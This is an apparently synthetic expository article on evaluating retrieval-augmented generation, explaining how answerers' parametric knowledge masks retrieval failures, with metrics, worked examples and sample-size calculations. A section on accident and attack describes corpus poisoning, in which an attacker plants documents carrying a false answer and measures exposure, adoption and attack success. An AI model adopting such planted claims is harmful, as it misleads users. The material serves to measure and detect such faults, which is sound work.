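# Detecting retrieval damage and poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation when the final answer hides it

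## The retrieval pipeline, the final answerer and the scores given to each

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. People can read, correct and replace the documents in a collection, but they can't easily inspect or revise the factual knowledge stored in a language model's parameters. Organisations now use RAG to answer questions from technical manuals, legal texts and scientific archives.

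A RAG system has two parts that can fail separately. The *retrieval stage* is everything involved in selecting passages before the reply is written: the collection, the index over it, the search program, any reordering step and any software agent that chooses what to search for. The *final answerer* is the language model that writes the reply. Tests often produce only an *end-to-end score*, which grades the reply against a reference answer. But a capable answerer also has *parametric knowledge*, meaning facts it learned in training, so it can often reply correctly even when the retrieval stage has found nothing useful or returned something false. *Masking* occurs when damage to retrieval has little or no effect on the end-to-end score.

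### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a public library has an assistant that answers questions from an encyclopedia of architecture, and a visitor asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. Finding the answer, Copenhagen, takes two passages. One names Jørn Utzon as the architect, and the other, from his biography, gives Copenhagen as his birthplace and Aalborg as the town where he grew up. In a test set, annotators would label these two passages as the *gold evidence* for the question.

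Much of the retrieval pipeline runs before a user asks a question. Software converts the *corpus*, the collection of documents to be searched, into plain text and splits it into *chunks*, the units that a search returns. Chunk sizes vary a good deal. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026), a method for diagnosing medical question-answering systems, used chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words), with neighbouring chunks sharing 100 tokens so that text at a boundary keeps some of its context.

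An *index* makes the chunks searchable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes storing each chunk in two forms. The sparse form supports matching by words, usually with a formula called BM25, which scores chunks higher for sharing words with the query, especially rare words. The dense form is an *embedding*, a vector from a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. Word matching works well for names and numbers, while embeddings are better suited to paraphrases. Neither clearly helps with the library's question, because the question does not contain the word "Utzon" and the biography may not mention the opera house near the birthplace.

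When the question comes in, the *retriever* scores the chunks against it and returns a shortlist, which a *reranker* may reorder. A retriever can use chunk vectors computed in advance, but a typical reranker processes the question and a chunk together, which takes far more computation per chunk and so is practical only on a shortlist. In the tests for *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, the reranker re-scored the top 100 results of a BM25 search. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that passes on the five best chunks after reranking. Those five are the *top-k context*, with k = 5.

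Even a chosen chunk may not reach the answerer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) treats *packing* as a separate step, in which the software fits the chosen chunks into a prompt of limited length, about 450 tokens in that study, and leaves out whatever does not fit.

The answerer receives the packed chunks, the question and an instruction, often to answer only from the context and to cite a passage for each claim. It might write that Jørn Utzon designed the opera house, citing one chunk, and that he was born in Copenhagen, citing another. The answerer generates these citations as text, like the rest of the reply, and no step in this pipeline checks them.

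In symbols, the whole process is

$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K)).$$

Here $q$ is the question and $K$ is the corpus of chunks. $R_k(q, K)$ is the set of up to $k$ passages that the retrieval stage selects from $K$ for $q$. $G$ is the final answerer, and $a$ is its reply. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses nearly the same formula but includes the instruction as a third input to the answerer. Omitting the instruction is harmless as long as it stays fixed.

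The question $q$ appears twice in the formula, once inside $R_k$ and once as a direct input to $G$. The direct route is what makes masking possible, since the answerer can always try to answer from $q$ alone. The original design already had this property. Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$p(a \mid q) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, z).$$

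The sum does not force $p(a \mid q, z)$ towards zero when the passage $z$ does not contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues listed it as an advantage that their system could produce correct answers that appeared in none of the retrieved passages. This helps users but makes the search harder to test.

### When a search agent collects the evidence

A single search works poorly for the library's question, because someone has to read the first result to know the useful second query ("Jørn Utzon"). In agentic RAG, a language model does the searching in a loop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes the loop as a policy by which the model looks at its working memory at each step and chooses to search, reason, use another tool or stop. When it stops, the answerer writes the reply from the final memory, $y = G(M_T)$. That memory holds the retrieved text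 and the agent's intermediate conclusions, right or wrong.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, separate the two. In the Wikipedia version of their system, the agent issues search terms, receives up to ten titles and chooses which paragraphs to read. It keeps a list of requirements (what it still needs to find) and a list of conclusions (what it considers supported). The software maintains a separate evidence store, with a record for every sentence of every paragraph the agent reads. Each record contains the paragraph's title, the sentence's position and an exact copy of the sentence. The agent can cite records but cannot create or alter them.

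On the library's question, the agent might search for the opera house, read that Utzon designed it, add "birthplace of Utzon" to its requirements, search again and read the biography. Retrieval ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns. The system then discards the submitted answer as a reply and makes a separate call to the same language model, which receives only the question and the collected records:

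$$a = G(q, E_T),$$

where $E_T$ is the evidence store at the end of retrieval. If the agent misread the biography and concluded "Aalborg", that conclusion stays behind, and the final answerer works from the biography's own sentences.

Diehl and Lim note that the final call cannot recover information the agent never discovered. This is true of information in the records, but the model that handles the final call also has parametric knowledge. If the agent never opened the biography, the model might still supply "Copenhagen" from training. Separating the calls keeps the agent's mistakes out of the reply, but it doesn't keep out the answerer's parametric knowledge. The design does give a tester an exact list of the material the answerer received.

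An agent can also lose evidence by never issuing the query that would have found it. For example, an assistant that never searches for Utzon's name will miss his biography even if it is intact in the index. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from the case where the retriever cannot reach a required passage. Both are failures of the retrieval stage, but they need different repairs.

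### Scores for the retrieval stage

*Recall@k* is the share of the gold passages that appear among the top $k$ results. If the library's assistant retrieves the opera house passage but misses the biography, its recall@5 on that question is 1/2. Muthyam uses the looser *Hit@k*, which is 1 if any retrieved chunk comes from the right source paragraph, so the assistant would score 1 here. *Retrieval success* is stricter and requires all the evidence needed for the question to be in the retrieved context.

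A retrieval score depends as much on how chunks are labelled correct as on the formula. Muthyam counts a chunk as correct only if it comes from the annotated source, because short answers turn up in many unrelated chunks. Sivakumar and colleagues check whether a chunk contains the reference answer, by exact wording, word overlap or similarity of meaning. That kind of check could count a passage about Copenhagen's opera house as evidence about Utzon.

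Recall ignores order. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) takes it into account by giving less credit to relevant passages further down the list. In the form that *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on dense retrieval, sets out for passages that are either relevant or not,

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k},$$

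where $r_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. With the two gold passages at ranks 1 and 2, nDCG@5 is 1. With the same passages at ranks 4 and 5 it falls to about 0.50, although recall@5 is 1 in both cases. nDCG has a gap that matters for poisoning: it gives no penalty for what sits below or between the relevant passages beyond the ranks they lose. A false document at rank 3, under two gold passages, leaves the score at a perfect 1.

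### Scores for the reply

The usual end-to-end scores for short answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. *Exact match* is 1 if the reply equals any one of the reference answers after the scorer strips punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply):

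$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference answer is "Copenhagen" and the assistant replies "Copenhagen, Denmark", exact match is 0. Word-level precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.67. This recall is measured over the words in an answer and is unrelated to recall@k. For each question, a scorer takes the best F1 over all reference answers, then averages these scores over questions.

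*Closed-book accuracy* is the answerer's accuracy when it gets no passages, and it estimates how well the answerer could do from parametric knowledge alone. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) notes that an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense without a context, so the closed-book run needs a different instruction from the ordinary run. Any difference in accuracy between the two runs may therefore not be due to the passages alone.

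*Faithfulness to context* compares the reply with the passages instead of with a reference answer. In the definition given by Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, a scorer breaks the reply into single statements and computes

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements supported by } R_k(q, K)}{\text{all statements in the reply}}.$$

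A reply that names Utzon and gives Copenhagen contains two statements. If the context lacks the biography, it supports only one of them, so faithfulness is 1/2 even though the reply is true. A reply that repeats a false passage from the context word for word has a faithfulness of 1.

The name can mislead, because a high value means that the passages and the reply agree, which they may do even if the answerer never used the passages. The same distinction applies to citations. *Citation support* means that the cited passage states or entails the claim, while *citation faithfulness* means that the answerer relied on that passage to produce the claim.

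### Four outcomes for one question

The library's assistant can find or miss the full evidence, and it can reply rightly or wrongly. That gives four outcomes:

| Gold evidence in the context | Reply | Recall@5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages | Copenhagen | 1 | 1 |
| Both passages | Aalborg | 1 | 0 |
| Opera house passage only | Copenhagen | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opera house passage only | Aalborg | 0.5 | 0 |

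If the assistant receives both passages, "Copenhagen" means the system worked as intended, while "Aalborg" is a reading error, since the biography mentions both towns. Without the biography, "Aalborg" may be a guess based on an unrelated chunk about a museum there. The assistant might also decline to answer (*abstention*). Exact match scores that 0 too, although it is arguably the best response from an assistant told to rely on its context.

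An end-to-end score cannot detect the remaining outcome, "Copenhagen" without the biography, because exact match is 1, just as it is when everything works. Sivakumar and colleagues call the corresponding cell of their grid a "lucky guess", although they sort replies by how closely they keep to the context, not just by whether they are right. The term doesn't quite fit here, since an answerer that learned the fact in training is not guessing. Still, the answer did not come from the encyclopedia, and the next visitor may ask about an architect whom the training data barely covered.

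Error analysis alone will not find correct answers given after retrieval failed. Diehl and Lim's chart of outcomes divides the wrong answers by whether the agent had read all the annotated evidence, but leaves the exact matches in one group. Separate averages for retrieval and answers don't help much either. If retrieval succeeds on 80% of questions and 80% of answers are correct, the share of all questions answered correctly after retrieval failed could be anything from 0 to 20%. Finding that share requires recording, for each question, both whether retrieval succeeded and whether the answer was correct.

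A little algebra shows how the damage disappears. Let $s$ be the share of questions with retrieval success, $A_1$ the accuracy on those questions and $A_0$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = sA_1 + (1-s)A_0.$$

If $s$ falls by $\Delta$ and the two accuracies stay the same, overall accuracy falls by $\Delta(A_1 - A_0)$. When the answerer does nearly as well without the evidence as with it, $A_1 - A_0$ is small, so a large loss of retrieval barely lowers the final score.

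### Accident and attack

The four outcomes don't show why the evidence went missing, and often the cause is accidental. Muthyam's pipeline, for instance, discards very short chunks. A filter like that could delete the last line of a biography, along with the birthplace it contains, before any search begins. An outdated copy of the corpus or an agent that stops too early can do similar harm.

Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as one who can add documents to the corpus, for example by editing public pages that feed it, but cannot read or delete existing ones. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to give a chosen false answer to chosen questions. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to make the system less reliable across many questions. Suppose an attacker plants an article that gives Utzon's birthplace as Malmö. *Poison exposure* is the share of questions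 for which the retrieved context includes at least one planted document. *Adoption* occurs when the answerer receives a planted document and asserts its claim. *Attack success rate* is the share of questions on which the reply gives the answer the attacker wanted, here "Malmö". A low rate can mean that search never returned the planted article, or that it did and the answerer still replied "Copenhagen".

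Planted documents and gold evidence can be retrieved together, so *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) sorts questions by whether each is present. Missing evidence with no planted document in the context suggests an ordinary fault, though not conclusively, since a system under attack can also fail for unrelated reasons. In a test, the experimenter has a list of the planted documents. The library has no such list, and a misprint in its encyclopedia could also put "Malmö" in the answerer's context.

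## How much of a retrieval loss reaches the final score

The accuracy formula above combines three numbers: the share of questions with retrieval success ($s$), accuracy on those questions ($A_1$) and accuracy on the rest ($A_0$). Rearranging it gives a straight line in $s$:

$$\text{accuracy} = sA_1 + (1-s)A_0 = A_0 + s(A_1 - A_0).$$

If the slope $A_1 - A_0$ is 0.25, a quarter of any loss in retrieval success reaches the final score. The identity holds for any system and any test set because it only groups the questions by whether retrieval succeeded and adds up their scores. Using it to predict a loss requires assuming that $A_1$ and $A_0$ stay constant as $s$ falls.

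*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing when to search, assumes that an answerer never replies correctly from wrong passages. Then $A_0 = 0$, and accuracy is $sA_1$, the retrieval success rate times the accuracy when retrieval succeeds. With $A_1 = 0.9$, a 20-point fall in retrieval success would lower accuracy by 18 points, which would be easy to notice. Measured systems fall between this case and the opposite extreme, $A_0 = A_1$, where retrieval could fail on every question without changing the score.

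### Abstention and the size of the gap

An answerer that lacks evidence can reply correctly, reply wrongly or decline. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, model all three with five probabilities. One is $s$. Two more, $d_1$ and $d_0$, are the chances that the answerer declines after retrieval succeeds and after it fails. The last two, $c_1$ and $c_0$, are the chances that a reply is correct, given that the answerer attempts one, again after success and after failure. An abstention never counts as correct, so

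$$A_1 = (1-d_1)\,c_1, \qquad A_0 = (1-d_0)\,c_0.$$

They fitted the model to 27 configurations: three datasets, three retrievers and three fairly small open models as answerers (Apertus 8B, Gemma3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B). They used 10,000 questions from each dataset and gave each answerer five passages per question. The fitting is Bayesian, so every estimate has a range of uncertainty, and it can also use labels from an imperfect automated judge.

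One of the datasets is FEVER, a fact-checking test in which the answerer labels a claim as supported or refuted. A third label, "not enough info", counts as abstention. With dense retrieval, $s$ was 0.603. The first four columns below are fitted values, and the last two are calculated from the formulas above.

| Answerer | $d_1$ | $d_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_0$ | $A_1$ | $A_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
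| Apertus | 0.063 | 0.245 | 0.903 | 0.810 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Gemma3 | 0.021 | 0.422 | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.027 | 0.462 | 0.954 | 0.894 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

If a fault in the index removes the evidence for another 20% of the claims and the conditional accuracies stay the same, accuracy falls by 4.7 points for Apertus, 8.0 for Gemma3 and 8.9 for Qwen3.5. Between half and three quarters of the damage therefore does not show up in the score for Gemma3 and Qwen3.5, and slightly more than three quarters does not for Apertus.

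Gemma3's larger drop comes almost entirely from its abstentions. When it attempts an answer, it is right 94% of the time without the evidence and 96% with it. If it kept those rates and never declined, a 20-point retrieval loss would lower its accuracy by 0.4 points. Its accuracy would probably fall somewhat more than that, since the claims it declines are likely to be harder. Gemma3 is the model whose behaviour reveals the retrieval fault, but a team that looks only at accuracy might conclude that it is the more fragile one.

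FEVER inflates $A_0$ because random guessing between two labels is right half the time. But the gap is not much wider on Natural Questions, where the questions are real Google queries and the reply has to match an open-ended reference answer. With dense retrieval on Natural Questions, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.24 for Apertus, 0.36 for Gemma3 and 0.34 for Qwen3.5. Both accuracies are much lower than on FEVER, but masking depends only on the difference between them.

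### Equal scores with different behaviour

The Natural Questions results also include a near tie. With dense retrieval, Apertus answered 23.9% of the questions correctly, Gemma3 24.2% and Qwen3.5 24.3%. These scores are low partly because von Däniken and colleagues required an exact match, including capitalization. All three answerers used the same retriever, which found the evidence for 34.7% of the questions.

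To tell the three apart, the model includes a quantity called *policy adherence*, the share of questions on which the answerer does what a cautious designer would want. It should answer correctly when the evidence is there and decline when it is not:

$$\text{policy adherence} = sA_1 + (1-s)\,d_0.$$

This is the accuracy formula with $d_0$ in place of $A_0$. Policy adherence was 0.164 for Apertus, 0.414 for Gemma3 and 0.496 for Qwen3.5. After a failed search, Apertus declined only 4% of the time, while Qwen3.5 declined about half the time. Subtracting the published rates of correct replies and abstentions leaves wrong answers on 73% of all questions for Apertus, 50% for Gemma3 and 40% for Qwen3.5. Users would have very different experiences with these three systems, which the accuracy score does not show.

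Policy adherence involves a value judgment because it counts a true answer from the model's parametric knowledge as a failure. This makes sense for a legal archive but less sense for a general assistant. Von Däniken and colleagues accept that other policies can be reasonable, such as giving a partial answer when the evidence is partial.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and treated the web pages cited in those sentences as the gold documents. They then scored eight models separately on questions where the top five results included all the gold documents and on the rest. GPT-5 answered 82.7% correctly when retrieval succeeded and 55.4% when it failed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 69.7% and 29.7%. The gap ranged from 27 to 41 points across the eight models, so a 20-point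 drop in retrieval success would lower accuracy by 5 to 8 points. GPT-5, which dates from 2025, had the narrowest gap and, on questions with a valid premise, the best closed-book accuracy. A newer model that can answer more questions without retrieval could have an even narrower gap.

Counting wrong answers would have been an even worse way to detect retrieval failure in this test. GPT-5 answered 15.5% of questions wrongly when retrieval succeeded and 18.1% when it failed. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of wrong answers fell from 20.3% to 18.3%, because it declined to answer more often when the evidence was missing. The failure showed up instead in its abstention rate, which rose from 10% to 52%.

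### How many questions it takes to notice

A small drop in accuracy is also hard to tell apart from chance. Suppose a team tests the system on one random sample of questions before the fault and on a different sample afterwards. It wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop (80% *power*). If the true rates before and after are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each sample needs about

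$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen 5% and 80%.

On FEVER, the 20-point retrieval loss lowers Apertus's score from 75.3% to about 70.6%. By the formula, detecting that drop takes roughly 1,400 questions in each sample, while Gemma3's larger drop takes about 470. If the team measures retrieval success itself, which falls from 60% to 40%, about 95 questions per sample are enough. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so when only a quarter of the retrieval loss reaches the final score, a test of that score needs roughly fifteen times as many questions as a test of retrieval.

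Running the same questions before and after the fault is cheaper. A question that gets the same mark both times says nothing about the change, so only the questions whose marks differ count. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard method for this design, McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went the other way. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions it needs:

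$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1q_1p_2q_2}\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $q_1 = 1 - p_1$, $q_2 = 1 - p_2$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between a question's two marks. If $\rho$ is 0.5, detecting the Apertus drop takes about 700 questions. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

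Those comparisons were between different models. A single answerer's marks before and after a retrieval fault should agree more often, because most questions keep exactly the same context. Suppose 20% of the questions lose their evidence and the answerer always gives the same reply to the same input, so the marks on the other 80% can't change. If accuracy on the affected questions falls from 0.85 to 0.61, and each question's two marks are independent, about 6.6% of all questions go from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right. The test then needs about 290 questions. A test of retrieval success on the same questions before and after the fault would need only about 30 if no question gains evidence, although the formula is rough for samples that small.

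Randomness in the replies reduces this saving. For example, von Däniken and colleagues ran their answerers at a temperature of 0.7, where the same prompt can produce different replies. Some marks would therefore change even on questions the fault did not affect.

A team that has only a calculator for independent samples may also underestimate how many questions the test needs, if it takes the calculator's figure for one sample and multiplies it by $1 - \rho$. Kotawala shows that with three widely used formulas and programs, this shortcut gives about half the required number. In the worked example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028. The team could then easily find no significant drop and take that as reassurance.

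### Closed-book accuracy is a poor substitute for $A_0$

Measuring $A_0$ requires knowing which searches failed. Closed-book accuracy is much easier to measure, since the team only has to switch the search off, but it is an unreliable substitute because it can be far higher or lower than $A_0$.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), short for redundancy-aware retrieval evaluation, provides the clearest case. Company reports and legal codes often state the same fact in several places, so a test that accepts only one passage as evidence will record a miss even when the retriever returns another passage stating the same fact. Cho and Lee split documents into single facts, used a language model to find other passages that state the same fact, and accepted any of them as gold evidence. Their benchmark, RedQA, has 2,418 questions that each require one to four facts. The table shows results for GPT-5 Mini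 as the answerer, averaged over nine retrievers that each returned ten passages. Gains are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Source of the questions | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain | Retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7 | 80.8 | 7.1 | 80.9 |
| Company filings | 42.3 | 55.9 | 13.5 | 42.5 |
| US legal code | 26.1 | 45.8 | 19.7 | 34.8 |
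| Patents | 25.0 | 58.4 | 33.4 | 60.6 |

Retrieval added between 7 and 33 points, with the largest gains where the model's closed-book accuracy was lowest. The small gain on the Wikipedia questions suggests that a fault in retrieval would do little harm there. Using the closed-book figure as $A_0$ leads to the same conclusion, because the identity then gives an $A_1$ of about 0.82 and a drop of less than 2 points in the final score for a 20-point retrieval loss.

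But Cho and Lee also split the questions four ways, by whether the model had answered correctly closed-book and whether the retrieved passages covered all the evidence. On the Wikipedia questions that the model could answer closed-book but whose ten retrieved passages lacked some of the evidence, it mostly abstained and answered only 9.6% correctly. If it did no better on the questions with incomplete evidence that it could not answer closed-book, $A_0$ is at most about 0.10 and $A_1$ is about 0.98. A 20-point retrieval loss would then lower the final score by nearly 18 points, about ten times the estimate from closed-book accuracy.

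In the other three domains, when the evidence was incomplete, the model still correctly answered about half of the questions it had got right closed-book. On company filings, it also answered 24.9% of the questions it had failed closed-book, presumably by combining part of the evidence with part of what it knew. When the evidence was complete, it correctly answered 82–83% of the questions it had failed closed-book on filings and legal code, and 71.3% on patents, where the technical text was evidently harder to use.

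The table contains another trap. On Wikipedia, accuracy and retrieval success are almost equal, which makes it look as if the model answered correctly exactly when the search succeeded. Subtracting $s$ from both sides of the identity gives

$$\text{accuracy} - s = (1-s)A_0 - s(1-A_1).$$

The first term counts the questions the answerer got right even though retrieval failed, and the second counts the ones it got wrong despite having the evidence. On Wikipedia the two nearly cancel. On company filings the first term is 13 points larger, and on patents the second is 2 points larger.

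Retrieval can also make small models fail questions they could answer without it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) added passages to questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without them. Accuracy on those questions fell by 51 points with noisy retrieval and by 42 points even with ideal retrieval. In smaller models, the quality of the passages made no significant difference to the loss, so it seems that any added text was enough to distract them.

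$A_0$ can also be well above closed-book accuracy. In *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 436 questions about combustion science, chosen because GPT-5 could not answer them unaided. Closed-book accuracy was about 23%. Accuracy was about 70% when the search returned the exact text segment behind a question, and still about 50% when it missed that segment. The models are unlikely to have already known that many answers, and in a separate run, accuracy was only 21% when they were given good combustion texts that did not contain the answers. Most likely, other segments in the collection contained enough of the same information, so many of the recorded misses were not complete misses.

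The effect on the final score therefore depends heavily on the type of fault. If the index lost individual segments at random, neighbouring segments could still supply the needed information, and a 20-point fall in retrieval success would lower the final score by about 4 points. If it lost everything on a topic, accuracy on questions about that topic would probably drop towards 21%, and the final score would fall by more than twice as much.

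### When the two accuracies move

More generally, $A_0$ describes the questions that the search was already missing, while a new fault takes evidence away from other questions. An exact account has to use those. If a share $\Delta$ of all questions loses its evidence and the other replies stay the same, the drop in accuracy is

$$\Delta\,(B_1 - B_0),$$

where $B_1$ and $B_0$ are the accuracies on the affected questions before and after the loss. The straight line gives the right answer only if $B_1 - B_0$ happens to equal $A_1 - A_0$.

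There is good reason to expect $A_0$ and $B_0$ to differ. Searches tend to fail on obscure subjects, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews evidence that language models also have less knowledge of them. In the library with the encyclopedia of architecture, the old failures would then mostly concern little-known architects, and $A_0$ would be low. Now suppose a disk error removes the biographies of the most famous architects. The answerer can still answer "Copenhagen" for Utzon without the biography, so $B_0$ is high and the score falls by less than the line predicts. $A_0$ also rises, because the failed searches now include easy questions. A team that tracked $A_0$ but not $s$ might think the system had improved.

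The number of facts a question needs has a similar effect. In RedQA, one retriever Cho and Lee tested found all the evidence for every Wikipedia question that needed one fact, but for only 66% of those that needed four. So the 9.6% comes largely from the more complicated questions, and it may be a poor guide to what would happen if the index lost the evidence for simple ones.

The FEVER results show that the line can overestimate the loss in accuracy. When von Däniken and colleagues replaced dense retrieval with word matching, retrieval success fell by almost 15 points, from 0.603 to 0.456. The line predicts a loss of 3.4 points for Apertus, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 75.3% to 75.9%. Gemma3 lost 4.0 points where the line predicts 5.8, and Qwen3.5 lost 4.3 where it predicts 6.6. In all three cases $A_0$ went up, for Apertus from 0.61 to 0.66. Replacing a retriever differs from damaging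 one because it changes the passages for nearly every question, including those where both searches succeed.

Accuracy can also fall while $s$ stays the same. In HotpotQA, the third dataset that von Däniken and colleagues used, every question needs two paragraphs. Dense retrieval found both for 15% of the questions and exactly one for 47%. Their figures for Qwen3.5 work out to an accuracy of 61% with both paragraphs, 31% with one and 5% with neither. A fault that removed the only paragraph found for a question would not change $s$, because that question already counted as a retrieval failure. But accuracy on such questions would fall by about 26 points if the model then answered them only as accurately as the other questions with neither paragraph. Recall@k would also fall, because it gives credit for partial evidence.

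Even a score that barely changes can be hard to interpret. *ANN Search* (2026) studies approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds close vectors without comparing the query with every chunk. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from ten passages after the experimenters replaced up to six of them with the next-nearest ones. The average grade that a language model gave the HotpotQA answers stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10, and grades on two other datasets with human-written reference answers moved by less than 1%. *ANN Search* presents this as evidence that faster, less exact indexes are good enough.

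Recall in that experiment means overlap with exact search results, so it could fall from 1.0 to 0.4 without losing any gold evidence. If so, $\Delta$ was close to zero and there was no damage to mask. The evidence may instead have disappeared and the model answered without it, which would make $B_1 - B_0$ small. Or the grades, all near the top of the scale, may have been too coarse to register a change. Without a record of retrieval success for each question, the flat scores fit all three explanations.

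## How the answerer makes up for missing or false passages, and when it cannot

An answerer can hide damage to retrieval in four ways. Suppose the library's assistant receives the passage about the opera house but not Jørn Utzon's biography. It may recall from training that he was born in Copenhagen, or find his birthplace in another retrieved passage, such as a timeline of Danish architects. If the context also contains a planted article that gives Malmö, the assistant may reject it because it conflicts with the model's training or with other passages. If nothing in the context is usable, the assistant may make up a birthplace.

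After a failed search, the answerer can still reply correctly by recalling the fact, using a second copy of the passage, or rejecting a false passage. All three raise $A_0$, the accuracy after a failed search. An invented birthplace is almost always wrong, but a visitor who doesn't know the answer can't tell that anything failed.

### Recall from parametric knowledge

In recall, the answerer receives a question and passages that do not contain the answer, and replies correctly anyway. Measuring how often this happens requires a way to judge whether the passages contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one that needs no reference answer. It defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. The answerer may have to combine facts from several passages, but not supply a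 missing connection. The opera house passage alone is therefore insufficient for the question about Utzon's birthplace. Adding the biography makes the context sufficient. So does adding the planted article, because the definition does not require $A'$ to be true.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each context was sufficient to answer its question, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Across three question sets, the best models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was labelled insufficient. Labelling errors explain little of this, since only about one in thirteen of the contexts labelled insufficient among those 115 examples was actually sufficient.

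The models still got many of these questions right after Joren and colleagues removed the ones they could answer closed-book, so recalling the whole answer can't be the only explanation. A passage can help without stating the answer. A chunk about Utzon's studies in Copenhagen does not give his birthplace, but it might lead a model that is unsure between two towns to choose the right one. The same kind of hint would mislead the model about an architect who studied away from home.

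When the larger models in that study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) could not work out the answer, they often gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. The models in a later paper, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), showed the same tendency, answering 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions that had enough. The paper cites a case in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Passages that don't contain the answer can evidently make a model more willing to guess.

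Several newer tests replace the two-way label with finer ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) covers questions that the passages answer only in part, where the model should answer some parts and decline others. It also describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu with five levels of evidence, on which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. *CLADE* (2026) tests how passages that mention only the broad family an answer belongs to lead a model to guess when it would otherwise abstain. In fact-checking, "not enough evidence" is one of the possible verdicts, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in one shared competition no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

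A model can also fill a single gap in a longer chain of facts from memory. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models chemistry questions that each needed one to four linked facts, and let each model search up to five times. On the questions a model could not answer closed-book, accuracy averaged 77.9% when the searches found something on every link and 49.2% when at least one link was missing. Presumably the models often knew the missing link but not the whole chain.

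The loss from a missing link was 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.8 for GPT-5, but 41.7 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote its own search queries, so links were missing on different questions for different models, and probably more often on hard ones. The losses are therefore not a reliable ranking of how well the models fill gaps.

### An instruction that blocks recall

Developers often tell the answerer to use only the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* shows how much difference this can make, using Llama 3.1 8B, compressed enough to run on a laptop, and 49 questions run three times each. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

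When given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions without them. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs.

This removes masking because it sets $A_0$ to zero, so almost every question that loses its evidence is marked wrong. But it also means users get fewer correct answers. With ordinary retrieval from an undamaged collection, the model scored 77.6%, about six points below its closed-book result. The search had missed the evidence for eight questions that the model could answer unaided. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers if it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" if it had the wrong ones.

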